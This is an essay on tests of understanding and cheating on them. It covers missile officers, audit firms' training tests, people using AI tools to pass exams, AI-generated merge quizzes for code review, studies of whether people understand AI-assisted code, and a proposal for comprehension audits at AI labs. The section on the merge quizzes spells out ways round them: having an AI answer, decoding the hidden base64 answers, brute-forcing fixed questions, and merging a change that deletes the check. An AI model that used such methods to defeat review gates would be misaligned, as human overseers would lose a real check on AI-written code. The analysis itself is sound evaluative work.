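The Air Force also created a Master Question File, a standard bank covering up to 500 things that crews must know, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changes Take Root in Missile Community*. Wilson had described a similar file for aircrews, covering the warnings and cautions they needed to be familiar with. As with the FAA's old question bank, giving out the questions makes sense for testing facts that crews have to memorise, but not for testing understanding.

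### Did the reform work?

Most of the evidence consists of impressions from people in or close to the missile force. When Lowther returned to the three bases a year later and interviewed more than 50 people, he found "a stark contrast" with his first visit. But he was judging changes his own team had helped bring about. A lieutenant at Malmstrom told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the "paranoia" had gone, while many others were waiting to see whether the improvements would last.

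In September 2016, a squadron commander at Minot said that less rigid testing had improved overall performance. Defense News' *At Minot, Signs of Morale Boost* (2016) quotes him but warns that the four airmen who met the press "barely count as anecdotal evidence". None of this shows whether officers had stopped sharing answers, since morale and performance could both improve while the sharing continued.

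Better data on morale were also hard to find. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) that the Defense Department had made progress on the changes recommended after 2014, but that the department's survey of the working environment contained unreliable data.

A long period without another scandal would be weak evidence that the reform had worked, because officers at Malmstrom may have shared answers for two years, with many colleagues aware of it, before an unrelated drug case exposed them. Recording only passes and failures also makes cheating harder to detect, because nobody can look for a squadron whose scores have suddenly become perfect. The Air Force could have kept the scores for that purpose while hiding them from the people who decide promotions. It could also repeat the surprise retest occasionally, with questions from outside the base,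 and see whether fewer officers pass than usual.

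## Cheating on internal training tests at audit firms

Auditors are professional reviewers who check a company's accounts and sign an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Regulators therefore want evidence that auditors understand the rules they apply, and some of it comes from tests at the end of online training courses. Hundreds of auditors copied the answers to these tests, even though they only had to pass, not get the perfect scores the missile officers wanted.

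Two US regulators have investigated cheating on audit firms' internal training tests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws that protect investors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of companies listed in the United States, including audits by foreign firms. Most of the cases involve the Big Four accounting networks: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

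### A pass mark that KPMG's auditors could edit

Many of KPMG's US auditors need about 120 hours of continuing education every three years to keep their licences, and the firm requires more. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the firm's tests were meant to show whether auditors understood accounting principles and other important topics. Auditors had three attempts at each test. Anyone who failed all three had to repeat the course and couldn't do audit work until they passed. Auditors also understood that failing could reduce their pay.

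People who had passed a test emailed images of their answers to colleagues or gave them printed copies. Junior staff did most of the sharing, but people of every rank took part, including partners in charge of audits. Some of these partners asked their subordinates for answers. The SEC didn't give a total. Nobody reported the sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm began investigating.

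Some auditors passed by lowering the pass mark. Until November 2015, the web link to each test contained the mark, for example "MasteryScore=70", and anyone could change it by editing the link. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times. Some people passed with less than 25 percent of the questions right, which is no better than guessing if each question has four options.

KPMG told the SEC about the cheating after its leaders learned of it, but some partners tried to hide their part in it. A colleague had texted one partner answers to a test on leases. He deleted the messages and encouraged the colleague to do the same and call it an accident.

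KPMG's $50 million penalty also covered a more serious offence. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its choice secret until it notifies the firm. Its 2013 inspections found faults in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. From 2015 to 2017, senior KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, partly through people the firm had hired from the PCAOB. In 2016, they had staff revise the paperwork for some of those audits after the firm had issued its reports, and the firm's inspection results improved substantially. The firm had preknowledge of its inspections, much as a test-taker can have preknowledge of exam questions.

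### EY's warnings

The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) also describes a flaw in EY's testing software that let people pass with as few as one correct answer. More than 200 auditors exploited it between 2012 and 2015. After a whistleblower reported the flaw, EY disciplined those involved and added warnings to its tests, but it didn't introduce new controls to detect cheating.

Between 2017 and 2021, 49 EY auditors sent or received answer keys to the ethics exams that most states require for an accounting licence. Hundreds more cheated on courses they took to keep their licences, including one meant to help them judge whether a client's accounts were fair. The SEC order doesn't break these numbers down by rank.

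In June 2019, two days after the SEC's order against KPMG, the head of EY's US firm reminded all staff that sharing answers was highly unethical. Another 91 auditors then asked for, used or shared answers. The warning may still have deterred some people, but nobody knows how many would have cheated without it. A firm can't tell whether its warnings work unless it also looks for cheating.

On the day of that message, the SEC asked EY about complaints of cheating, and an EY employee reported receiving answers to an ethics exam from a colleague. EY's reply the next day left out the employee's report. Senior lawyers at the firm knew about the omission within days, but the firm never corrected it. About nine months later, the SEC learned of the problem from the PCAOB, which EY had eventually told. According to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022),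 the $100 million penalty covered both the cheating and the misleading reply, and was the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm.

Many of those who cheated told EY's investigators that they knew it was wrong but had too much work or couldn't pass after several attempts. Those who were short of time may have understood the subject well, but those who kept failing probably didn't, and the copied answers hid that from the firm.

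### The Dutch firms

The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024) concerns the head of the audit division at KPMG's Dutch firm, where even the people responsible for preventing cheating were involved in it. It describes hundreds of staff sharing test answers between 2017 and 2022, mostly by email. The tests covered US accounting rules, independence from clients and professional integrity. Some staff worked together on tests meant to measure individual knowledge.

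Hogeboom had a subordinate sit with him during a test in 2018, received answers from another in 2019, and got help from several others in 2020. In 2021, the chairman of the supervisory board, which oversees the firm's management, took two tests with a staff member sitting next to him. He left one test early for a meeting, and the staff member finished it for him.

KPMG's Dutch firm told regulators in March 2022 that it had no indications of answer sharing, but it hadn't investigated. It had known since 2020 that hundreds of people at a KPMG centre in India, some of whom worked on its audits, had shared answers. A whistleblower reported cheating at the Dutch firm itself in July 2022, and another reported cheating by Hogeboom in June 2023. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, then asked five other large firms to investigate themselves, according to DutchNews.nl's *AFM asks other accountancy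 firms to check for cheating* (2023).

Staff cheated on internal training tests at several audit firms, including the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY. The PCAOB (2025) found that hundreds of people at each of these three firms were involved between 2018 and 2022, and that the tests covered topics including independence and professional integrity. Schweppe (2026), in *Lessen uit een ongemakkelijk dossier*, writes that staff shared answers, took tests together or used other unauthorised help.

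| Firm | People involved | Highest rank named | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, US | No total given | Partners in charge of audits | $50 million, partly for using secret inspection lists |
| EY, US | 49 on ethics exams and hundreds on other tests | Not given | $100 million, partly for misleading the SEC |
| KPMG, Netherlands | Hundreds | Head of audit division and chairman of supervisory board | $25 million, partly for false statements to the PCAOB |
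| Deloitte, Netherlands | Hundreds | Senior leaders | $3 million |
| PwC, Netherlands | Hundreds | Senior leaders | $3 million |
| EY, Netherlands | Hundreds | Partners | $2.5 million |

The PCAOB's figures include people who received questions or answers and didn't report it, so some of those counted may not have used them. The PCAOB fined Hogeboom a further $150,000 and barred him from working for the firms it regulates. He and the four Dutch firms neither admitted nor denied the findings, while KPMG and EY in the United States admitted the findings against them.

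Regulators imposed the three largest penalties partly for conduct other than cheating, and the other three firms paid less because they had cooperated. Such penalties give firms a strong reason to be honest with regulators but much less reason to find out whether their tests work.

### When a record of completion is enough

KPMG's Dutch firm had data that might have exposed some of the cheating. Its training platforms recorded when people opened and completed courses and tests, which might have shown that someone had finished too quickly or that two colleagues had taken a test together. But the PCAOB found that the firm monitored only whether people had completed them.

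If an internal training test serves as a compliance record, an audit firm needs only a recorded pass. Licensing bodies require evidence of training, and the pass provides it whether or not the auditor understood the course. Staff want to pass quickly because they have clients waiting. A harder test would leave managers with more auditors who couldn't work because they had failed, and the person who wrote it would get the complaints. Investors might benefit from a harder test, but they never see the test.

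A firm that wanted to find out who understood the material would worry if everyone passed, because the test would have identified nobody who needed help. It would use the wrong answers to improve the course, and it would let people admit confusion without losing pay. KPMG's rules did the opposite. The firm most needed to know about auditors who had failed twice, but those auditors had the most to gain from asking a colleague for the answers.

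Allowing several attempts also weakens a test, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an auditor who doesn't understand the subject has a 30 percent chance of passing on each attempt. If she learns nothing between attempts, her chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Retakes make sense for training, because people may study after they fail, but the record should show how many attempts they needed.

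Most of the reforms were about honesty. The SEC required KPMG's US firm to review its controls, hire an independent consultant and give auditors at least 12 hours of ethics training a year. The Dutch firms were slow to add warnings to their tests. *US Regulator Fines Dutch Affiliates of Deloitte, EY, PwC $8.5M* (Ho, 2025) reports that PwC began adding them in 2020 and still hadn't covered all its mandatory courses by the end of 2022.

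The AFM placed the four Dutch firms under intensive supervision. Its programme for KPMG includes an analysis of the causes, new procedures to prevent and detect answer sharing, and changes to the firm's culture (AFM, *PCAOB imposes administrative fine of $ 25 mln on KPMG Accountants Nederland*, 2024). KPMG's Dutch chief executive, Stephanie Hottenhuis, called the conclusions "damning" and said the firm had punished people at all levels, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's Dutch chief executive called the findings disappointing (Deloitte Netherlands, *Deloitte Nederland treft een schikking met PCAOB*, 2025).

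Pursuing individuals from outside the firms seems to have been harder. Questions in the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025) cite a newspaper report that the accountants' professional body had given up its search for members who cheated, and attribute this partly to a lack of cooperation from the large firms.

If these reforms succeed, fewer people will share answers. But an honest auditor who passes an easy test on the third attempt will still have the same record as a colleague who understood everything the first time.

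### Did cheating lead to worse audits?

The SEC's two orders and the PCAOB's order against Hogeboom don't link any faulty audit to someone who had cheated. The regulators didn't need to show a link, because they were punishing failures of integrity and quality control.

In 2017, the SEC settled charges that KPMG's US firm had failed to audit an oil and gas company properly, and ordered the firm's auditors to take at least 12 hours of extra training. Some of them cheated on the training tests, so a pass couldn't show whether the training had fixed the problem. KPMG later made everyone covered by the order retake the tests.

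When the AFM fined BDO, a smaller accounting firm, it concluded that the effects of the cheating seemed limited, because internal tests played a fairly small part in the firm's quality control. BDO had also made a plausible case that it ensured its staff were competent in several other ways. The AFM reached the same conclusion about another firm, Forvis Mazars. This is reassuring about the audits, though it rests partly on what the firms told the AFM. But the cheating seems to have done little harm partly because the firms didn't depend on the tests, which is less reassuring about the tests themselves.

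A better study would compare inspection results for similar audits led by people who had and hadn't cheated. It would have to account for workload, because overworked auditors may be more likely both to cheat and to make mistakes. It would also have to exclude KPMG's US inspection results for 2016, because KPMG staff had tampered with the paperwork. Until someone does such a study, the best reason to suspect harm is that some EY auditors said they had cheated because they couldn't pass the tests.

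### Getting the answers from AI

KPMG Australia had already had a scandal over staff sharing test answers when its staff began using AI tools to answer tests. The PCAOB fined the firm $450,000 over the answer sharing. The firm took action against 46 people, including 16 partners, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by Its Auditors* (2021). A statement from KPMG Australia (2021) describes clearer warnings, closer monitoring and training that told staff not to share answers.

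In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia took a course on AI that required participants to download a reference manual. The partner uploaded the manual to an AI tool to help answer a test question, according to Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training*. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the firm fined the partner about A$10,000 and required them to retake the test. The firm had found 28 such cases since July, all but one involving staff at manager level or below.

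HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that the firm found the cases after introducing new monitoring tools in 2024. Its chief executive, Andrew Yates, called AI use "a very hard thing to get on top of". The firm plans to report AI cheating separately in its annual results, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. This figure would be useful, but it will depend on both how many people cheat and how well the monitoring works.

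AI tools also defeat two of the main protections against sharing answers. Replacing the questions makes a colleague's old answers useless, but an AI tool can answer new questions. Sharing answers also involves at least two people, either of whom might report it, and whistleblowers exposed much of the cheating at EY and at KPMG's Dutch firm. When someone uses an AI tool alone, no accomplice can report them. The hospital's reviewer could paste the migration plan and all five questions into an AI tool and have her answers within a minute.

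The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body with more than 500,000 students, has largely ended remote exams from March 2026 in response to AI cheating. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* reports that its chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods were advancing faster than safeguards. One student described a friend photographing exam questions and giving them to a chatbot. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) says ACCA still allows remote exams in exceptional cases, such as for medical reasons or where there is no exam centre.

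Exam centres are practical for a qualification that people take once, but they would be expensive for the short tests that auditors take throughout their careers. Firms put those tests online largely so that staff could fit them around other work.

Exam rooms aren't completely secure either. In November 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted using a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI in both rounds. He had answered 159 of the 160 multiple-choice questions in the first round correctly, according to *Top scorer on South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed to cheating* (Bureau of AI, 2026). *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring* (Park, 2026) reports that the scandal has also renewed doubts about the fairness of the country's main accountancy exam.

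## Quizzes that developers must pass before merging AI-written code

Auditors could copy one another's answers because they all took the same tests. A quiz about a particular piece of code can be different every time. Since 2025, a few developers have published tools that use AI to write such quizzes and block new code until someone has answered the questions.

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove (the diff). A colleague reviews and approves it, and someone then merges it into the main code. Many approvals consist only of "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), which is very little evidence that the reviewer read the code. If an AI system wrote the change, it may be merged without anyone having read it.

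### Three merge quizzes

*PR Quiz* describes a tool of the same name by a developer known online as dkamm. The tool runs on GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code. When a reviewer approves a change of at least 100 lines, an OpenAI model writes multiple-choice questions about it, and the reviewer has to pass before anyone can merge the change. By default, the reviewer gets three attempts and ten minutes, but a team can allow unlimited attempts.

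Because of the 100-line threshold, a reviewer would face no questions about a one-line change that deletes a hospital's old appointment records, and an author could avoid the quiz by splitting a large change into small ones. The quiz also opens at a temporary public web address, and dkamm doesn't mention any check on who answers it.

Commit Comprehension Gate tests the developer who made the change instead of the reviewer. As its maker, IslandBytes, explains in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers*, Anthropic's model Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the diff, and the developer has to get all three right. The developer can retry without limit, and the questions stay the same until the code changes.

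The tool accepts answers only from the author's account, so a teammate can't post them. IslandBytes writes that bots can't pass either, but nothing stops the author from pasting in an AI system's answers. The author can also find the correct answers on the page. To avoid needing a database, the tool stores them in a hidden part of the comment that contains the questions. They are encoded in base64, which anyone can decode with a free decoder.

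PR Guard also tests the author, but with three questions that require written answers. A language model writes the questions and judges whether the answers show understanding (Mohammad, *PR Guard*, 2025). If it rejects them, it gives a reason and the change stays blocked. The tool's page on Product Hunt, a site for new products, mentions no limit on attempts (Product Hunt, *PR Guard*, 2025).

Developers can't guess written answers from a list of options, but they can have a language model write them. Mohammad acknowledges this and says that PR Guard "depends heavily on developer culture". When PR Guard rejects an answer, it gives reasons, which makes cheating easier because the developer can paste them into an AI tool and ask for a better answer.

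| | PR Quiz | Commit Comprehension Gate | PR Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | An OpenAI model | Claude | A language model |
| Who answers | The reviewer | The author of the change | The author of the change |
| Type of answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, three out of three to pass | Written, judged by a model |
| Attempts | Three by default, or unlimited | Unlimited | No stated limit |
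| What it trusts people to do | Answer personally and without AI | Answer without AI and ignore the hidden answers | Write their own answers |

Quizzing the developer who submits AI-written code makes sense because that developer may be the first person who needs to understand it. But the colleague reviewing the change could still approve it without reading it.

### How often guessing works

Suppose a check has three questions with four options each, and a developer who hasn't read the code has to get all three right. Her chance of passing by blind guessing is (1/4)³, or one in 64. If she can make *a* attempts, her chance of passing at least once is

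1 − (1 − 1/64)ᵃ.

A developer who guesses at random on three four-option questions, and must get all three right, has a 1 in 64 chance of passing on each attempt and about an 8 percent chance of passing within five attempts. If cues in the wording let her rule out two wrong options per question, those chances rise to 1 in 8 and about 49 percent.

| Attempts | Blind guessing | Two options ruled out |
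|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 33% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 49% |

These figures hold if each question has exactly one right answer, every attempt brings new questions, and she learns nothing from failing. Her guesses must also be independent, and the cues must always leave her with the right option and one wrong one. Real questions will vary. Most developers know something about the code they submit, so their chances of passing should be better.

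The assumption that each attempt brings new questions doesn't hold for Commit Comprehension Gate. Its questions stay the same, so a developer can pass by trying every combination of answers. If there are three questions with four options each, she needs at most 64 attempts, or eight if she can rule out two options per question. If she finds out which answers were wrong, she needs at most four, because she can try a new option for every unsolved question each time.

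Without the retries that the tools allow, a developer who understands the code well and has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right would fail 27 percent of the time. With three attempts at new questions, she would pass about 98 percent of the time, but a developer with only a 60 percent chance on each question would also pass about 52 percent of the time. A single attempt at ten questions, with a pass mark of eight, would separate the two much better, passing the first developer 93 percent of the time and the second 17 percent. But few people would want to answer ten questions every time they changed some code.

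### Objections to PR Quiz

When dkamm announced PR Quiz on the forum Hacker News in July 2025, the thread, *Show HN* (2025), got 30 comments. Several people pointed out that another AI could answer the questions. One joked that someone would announce a tool for this the following week, and dkamm joked back, "Cluely 2.0", referring to an AI product advertised as a way to cheat. The objection is serious because the AI system that wrote the code could also take the quiz.

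Another commenter suggested submitting a change that removes the quiz. Someone replied that a team could require human review for any change to the checks. A third person thought it would be mad to protect the checks this way while letting people skip reviews of the code that customers use.

Some people doubted that a language model could be trusted to know the right answers. One asked what would happen if it made a mistake, and dkamm didn't reply. The commenter azhenley described an alternative from a 2019 research project, which asked programmers about their code and checked the answers by analysing the program. This method doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but it only works for questions whose answers a program can calculate.

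One commenter raised the more basic objection that good reviewers compare the code with their own idea of how someone could or should have done the task, and that a quiz might not encourage this. dkamm replied that the questions could improve if the model also saw the rest of the code, the design documents and the team's discussions, since PR Quiz used only the changes and comments. That context might produce better questions about how a change affects the rest of the system, but a reviewer can answer questions about what the code does without considering whether it should do something else.

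Others liked the idea. One described a bug in a laid-off employee's code. Both reviewers still worked at the company, but neither could explain what the code did. dkamm agreed that the tool could also cover human-written code, and added that companies would surely love to track reviewers' scores. Another commenter said they would probably discipline or fire developers who often failed, and someone replied that those developers would soon get AI to take the quiz. The missile officers had similarly shared answers when under pressure over their scores.

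### Is anyone using them?

There is very little evidence that teams rely on these tools, and apparently no published trial of whether they improve understanding. Product Hunt's *Commit Comprehension Gate* showed no followers or reviews, but the page dates from launch day. PR Guard had one follower. These are poor measures of use because teams can install the tools without following them there. IslandBytes was still asking for feedback from people who had tried the gate on real code, and Mohammad wrote that it was not yet clear how PR Guard would work in a large codebase.

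A useful trial would require a quiz for a random subset of changes, then later ask the developers new questions about all the changes, to be answered without AI help. It could also compare how many faults reached users from changes with and without a quiz.

### Do people understand code that AI helped them write?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the related question of whether people who get help from AI understand the code less well. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

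Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent. Two who had it write code and then asked it questions to improve their understanding averaged 86 percent. The groups were small, and the difference may just mean that more careful programmers asked more questions.

That quiz tested knowledge of a library rather than of the participants' own code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to a merge quiz in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. A language model then wrote 12 questions about each student's code.

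| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Identify which of two snippets is yours | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if a snippet changed | 74% | 75% |

The agent users did worse on every type of question except prediction, which is the type closest to the understanding a reviewer needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing the code. Failing to recognise a snippet matters less for a reviewer, who can look at the code again before approving it. But agent users also had trouble explaining what their code was for, even when they could see the relevant snippet.

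The students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users had started with better code but understood it less, and these effects seem to have cancelled each other out.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar trade-off among 55 first-year students. Those who used ChatGPT scored 89 percent on three programming tasks, compared with 69 percent for students who could only search the web. But the ChatGPT users scored lower on ten open questions about the work, with 41 percent compared with 53 percent. Immediately after the session, 48 percent of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of the other students. This is mostly evidence about memory, although some of the questions covered general programming concepts.

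Not every experiment found that AI reduced understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without the AI assistant Copilot and then with it. Copilot improved their results on the tasks but not their scores on a comprehension test. Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour's experience with the application, which may have raised their comprehension scores and hidden some harm from Copilot.

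*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 students as they read short pieces of Java code, sometimes with an AI chatbot to explain them. They scored close to the maximum on questions about the code with or without the chatbot. Some students said they had skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanation instead, so the questions may have been too easy to show who had read the code carefully.

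Together, the experiments give good reason to doubt that working code shows its author understands it. They provide less evidence about experienced developers working on their own systems, because most participants were students and the tasks took an hour or less. The AI tools were also much weaker than those available now. Better tools may explain code more clearly, but they also give people fewer reasons to look at it.

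### How the researchers prevented empty passes

Shen and Tamkin needed quiz scores that reflected understanding, so they had to deal with many of the same shortcuts that threaten merge quizzes. In the first of their early trials, 35 percent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. In the next, they gave stricter warnings, but about 25 percent still used it, including on the quiz. They then moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens, and the recordings showed nobody breaking the rule. A company could also record its developers' screens, though the developers would probably resent it.

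Recordings also showed people scrolling between questions to find answers, as test-wise students do. The researchers split the quiz into pages so that no question gave away the answer to another on the same page. Commit Comprehension Gate and PR Guard each post all three questions in one comment, so a clue in one question can help a developer answer another.

Balepur and colleagues didn't tell the students beforehand that there would be a quiz, and they hid the code during it, apart from the snippets in the questions. To check whether the wording of the recall questions gave away the answers, they had two students who hadn't seen the code answer 12 of them. These two got 38 percent right, when chance was 50 percent. This no-text baseline comes from a very small sample, but none of the makers of the three merge quizzes reports measuring one.

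Researchers in the same study checked a sample of 40 AI-written reasoning questions, and the marked answer was correct in all of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model had less room for error than it would in a merge quiz, because it only had to fill in six templates with details from each student's code. The templates also kept the same basic answers, so developers could soon learn them if a company reused the templates for every change.

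Bergh and Vassar asked open questions and hid the code. Three people marked each answer without knowing whether the student had used ChatGPT. Two days later, students answered the same questions again online, where they could have looked up the answers, but average scores barely changed. White and colleagues left the code visible but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions, which discouraged people from waiting until the quiz to read the code.

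Answers to open-ended questions still need careful marking, because a developer can give a convincing account of how the work went and be wrong about the code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) therefore separates accounts of the work from explanations of the code, and checks the explanations against what the developer submitted. PR Guard's model can also compare answers with the diff, but Mohammad notes that the model's ability to understand complex code is in doubt.

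### Interviews about code

Teachers can also question students in person. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a software project course in which the heaviest AI users understood very little of their code midway through. After instructors pointed this out to particular teams, those teams understood their code better the following week, some without using AI any less.

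Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026) studied a more systematic version at Utah State University in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*. In 2025, an introductory programming course with 96 students dropped its ban on AI for assignments. The submitted code, which had previously determined the whole assignment mark, now counted for 30 percent, and a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant or the instructor counted for the other 70 percent. The course kept its supervised written exams.

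The student first summarises the problem and describes the solution in plain English with the source code hidden, using a plan written for the assignment. The interviewer and student then open the code, and the student explains how each part of the plan corresponds to it. A plan that merely copies the assignment earns no credit. Because the interviewer can ask about any part of the code, a student who has prepared only a general description should struggle.

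Exam scores didn't differ significantly from the previous two years, although students appeared to use more AI. The share of characters they pasted into their programs instead of typing rose from 61 to 68 percent. They spent about as long on their assignments as before. These results suggest that students can use AI without learning less if they know someone will question them, but the course had also replaced lectures with videos and classroom exercises, which may have helped. The exam questions were identical in all three years, so some students may have known what to expect.

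Most students spent less than 15 minutes preparing for each interview, mainly by rereading their code. Three mentioned practising their explanations more as the semester went on, and another three trying to predict the questions. That isn't much rehearsal, but the course was using interviews for the first time. The interviews were also spread over two days, and the assistants worked from a shared set of questions for each assignment, so students who went first could have told the others what to expect.

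The most common complaint, from 31 of 92 students, was that some assistants asked harder questions or marked more harshly than others. One student, whose interview lasted an hour and 20 minutes with an assistant who made up his own questions, wanted every assistant to run interviews in exactly the same way. That would be fairer but would also make the questions easier to predict. Interviewers could instead agree on what a good answer must show and vary the questions according to each student's code.

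Interviews also take a lot of time. Interviewing 96 students for 15 minutes each takes 24 hours per assignment, which the course divided among 11 assistants. A software team that merged 100 AI-written changes a day would need 25 hours of interviews every day, so it could question people about only a few of them.

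## A proposal to audit what AI researchers understand of their own work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI systems. The audits would cover a sample of research, since a company may not be able to question people about every change. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, without letting AI answer for them. If nobody could explain the work, the auditors would bar the company from using it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI developer that already requires such evidence of understanding before further work can proceed.

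They argue partly that ordinary review is becoming less thorough. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks "at raw code anymore". They also studied 2,135 open-source AI code repositories. Among merged changes with no detectable AI use, people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent in 2026, much as in early 2024. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the earlier rate, and to 36 percent on changes with traceable AI use. Some of that fall may only reflect longer changes, since a reviewer who leaves the usual two comments on twice as much code halves the rate.

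### Who has to explain what

An audit covers a "contribution", which could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model learns. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes, while a merge quiz covers only one. The people who directed the work and accepted its results answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. They are much like the hospital's reviewer, because the AI's work goes no further unless they accept it.

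The proposal sets three tiers of required understanding. The questions in the table are invented examples.

| Tier | What it covers | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team worked | What happens if this input is missing? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | How did you get this accuracy figure, and which runs failed? |
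| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Why did this training make the model better at arithmetic? |

Contributors only have to answer the last question as well as the rest of the field could. If the audit required more, nearly every team would fail, because nobody can fully explain why large models behave as they do.

The standard applies to the group. For each question about an important part of the work, at least one person in the room must be able to answer it, and it can be a different person each time.

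### How an audit would run

Ideally, the auditors would be outsiders with specialist technical knowledge who work inside the company for months. They would choose some contributions at random, and others because the work is important or seems not to have been looked at closely. They would then study the code, design documents and records of decisions without telling the team.

At that point they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, for example because the records already show close human involvement. They can't drop a contribution they picked at random, because the random sample would then gradually turn into a sample of whatever looked suspicious, and its failure rate would no longer describe the company as a whole.

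Once the auditors decide to go ahead, they notify the organisation responsible, which proposes who will attend. The meeting must happen before anyone has time to make up for a lack of understanding, though the proposal doesn't specify a number of days. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the company must treat the contribution as failed until the meeting takes place.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display parts of their work, but not to analyse it or write answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors summarise each answer back to the speaker, so nervous people and non-native speakers can correct misunderstandings.

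The audit has three grades. A single critical gap means failure, however good the other answers are. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or knowledge the team lost when someone left, and comes with a deadline for closing the gaps. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining staff two months to learn what a departed colleague knew.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

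### Case A

The paper includes two fictional audits, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable drafted and the researchers edited. They illustrate the method and are not evidence that it works. In Case A, a five-person team has built a program that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model. The program gives each completed run a single score that combines accuracy, a test for lost abilities and a safety filter, and automatically passes the best version of the model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 percent of the code.

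The team's lead describes the program fluently. When an auditor asks why it uses one combined score instead of a separate threshold for each test, he explains that separate thresholds held up too many batches and that the team tuned the combined score on six earlier batches. Both are good answers. The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking.

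The auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague looks and finds that the code instead fills in any missing result with the median of the completed runs, and nobody in the room knows whether an unfinished run has ever won.

An unfinished run could easily have won. Suppose the three tests count equally, and a run stops after scoring 90 for accuracy. If the medians on the other two tests are 95 and 97, the program uses them as the missing scores and gives the run an average of 94. That beats a completed run with scores of 88, 96 and 97, which averages 93.7. Other teams then receive a model with a safety score that nobody measured.

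The team passes the part of the audit on design but fails the part on how the software behaves, so it fails overall. It can't hand over any more models until it has found out whether an unfinished run ever won, fixed the scoring, and shown that it understands the program.

The lead's answer was wrong but sensible, since most people would expect the program to leave out unfinished runs. An examiner working through a fixed list of questions might have accepted it. The auditor exposed the gap in the lead's understanding by asking for the line of code. Bodkin and colleagues use the case to argue for follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer.

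They also use this example to argue that good statistics can't show that people understand their work, because the code had passed its tests and someone had reviewed every change. They are right, but statistics did help the auditors choose this team, whose output had tripled while review comments per line had fallen.

Case B shows how narrow the standard is. An engineer notices a strange benchmark result, lists three possible causes, reruns the benchmark with a different random seed on a different machine, and reports only the second result. Under questioning, he admits that he can't justify leaving out the first result. He still passes, because he knows what he did and can see the weakness when someone points it out. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement that calls for advice, and think teams will be more honest if such errors don't count as failures.

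That is a reasonable rule for measuring whether people are losing track of their work. But a company that needs reviewers to notice errors for themselves would want to know that this engineer hadn't noticed one, and the grade alone wouldn't show that.

### How many audits does it take?

Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on finding at least one failure if failures are common. Suppose a share *p* of all contributions would fail. The chance that *n* randomly chosen audits all miss them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a probability *d* of finding at least one, auditors therefore need

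*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*),

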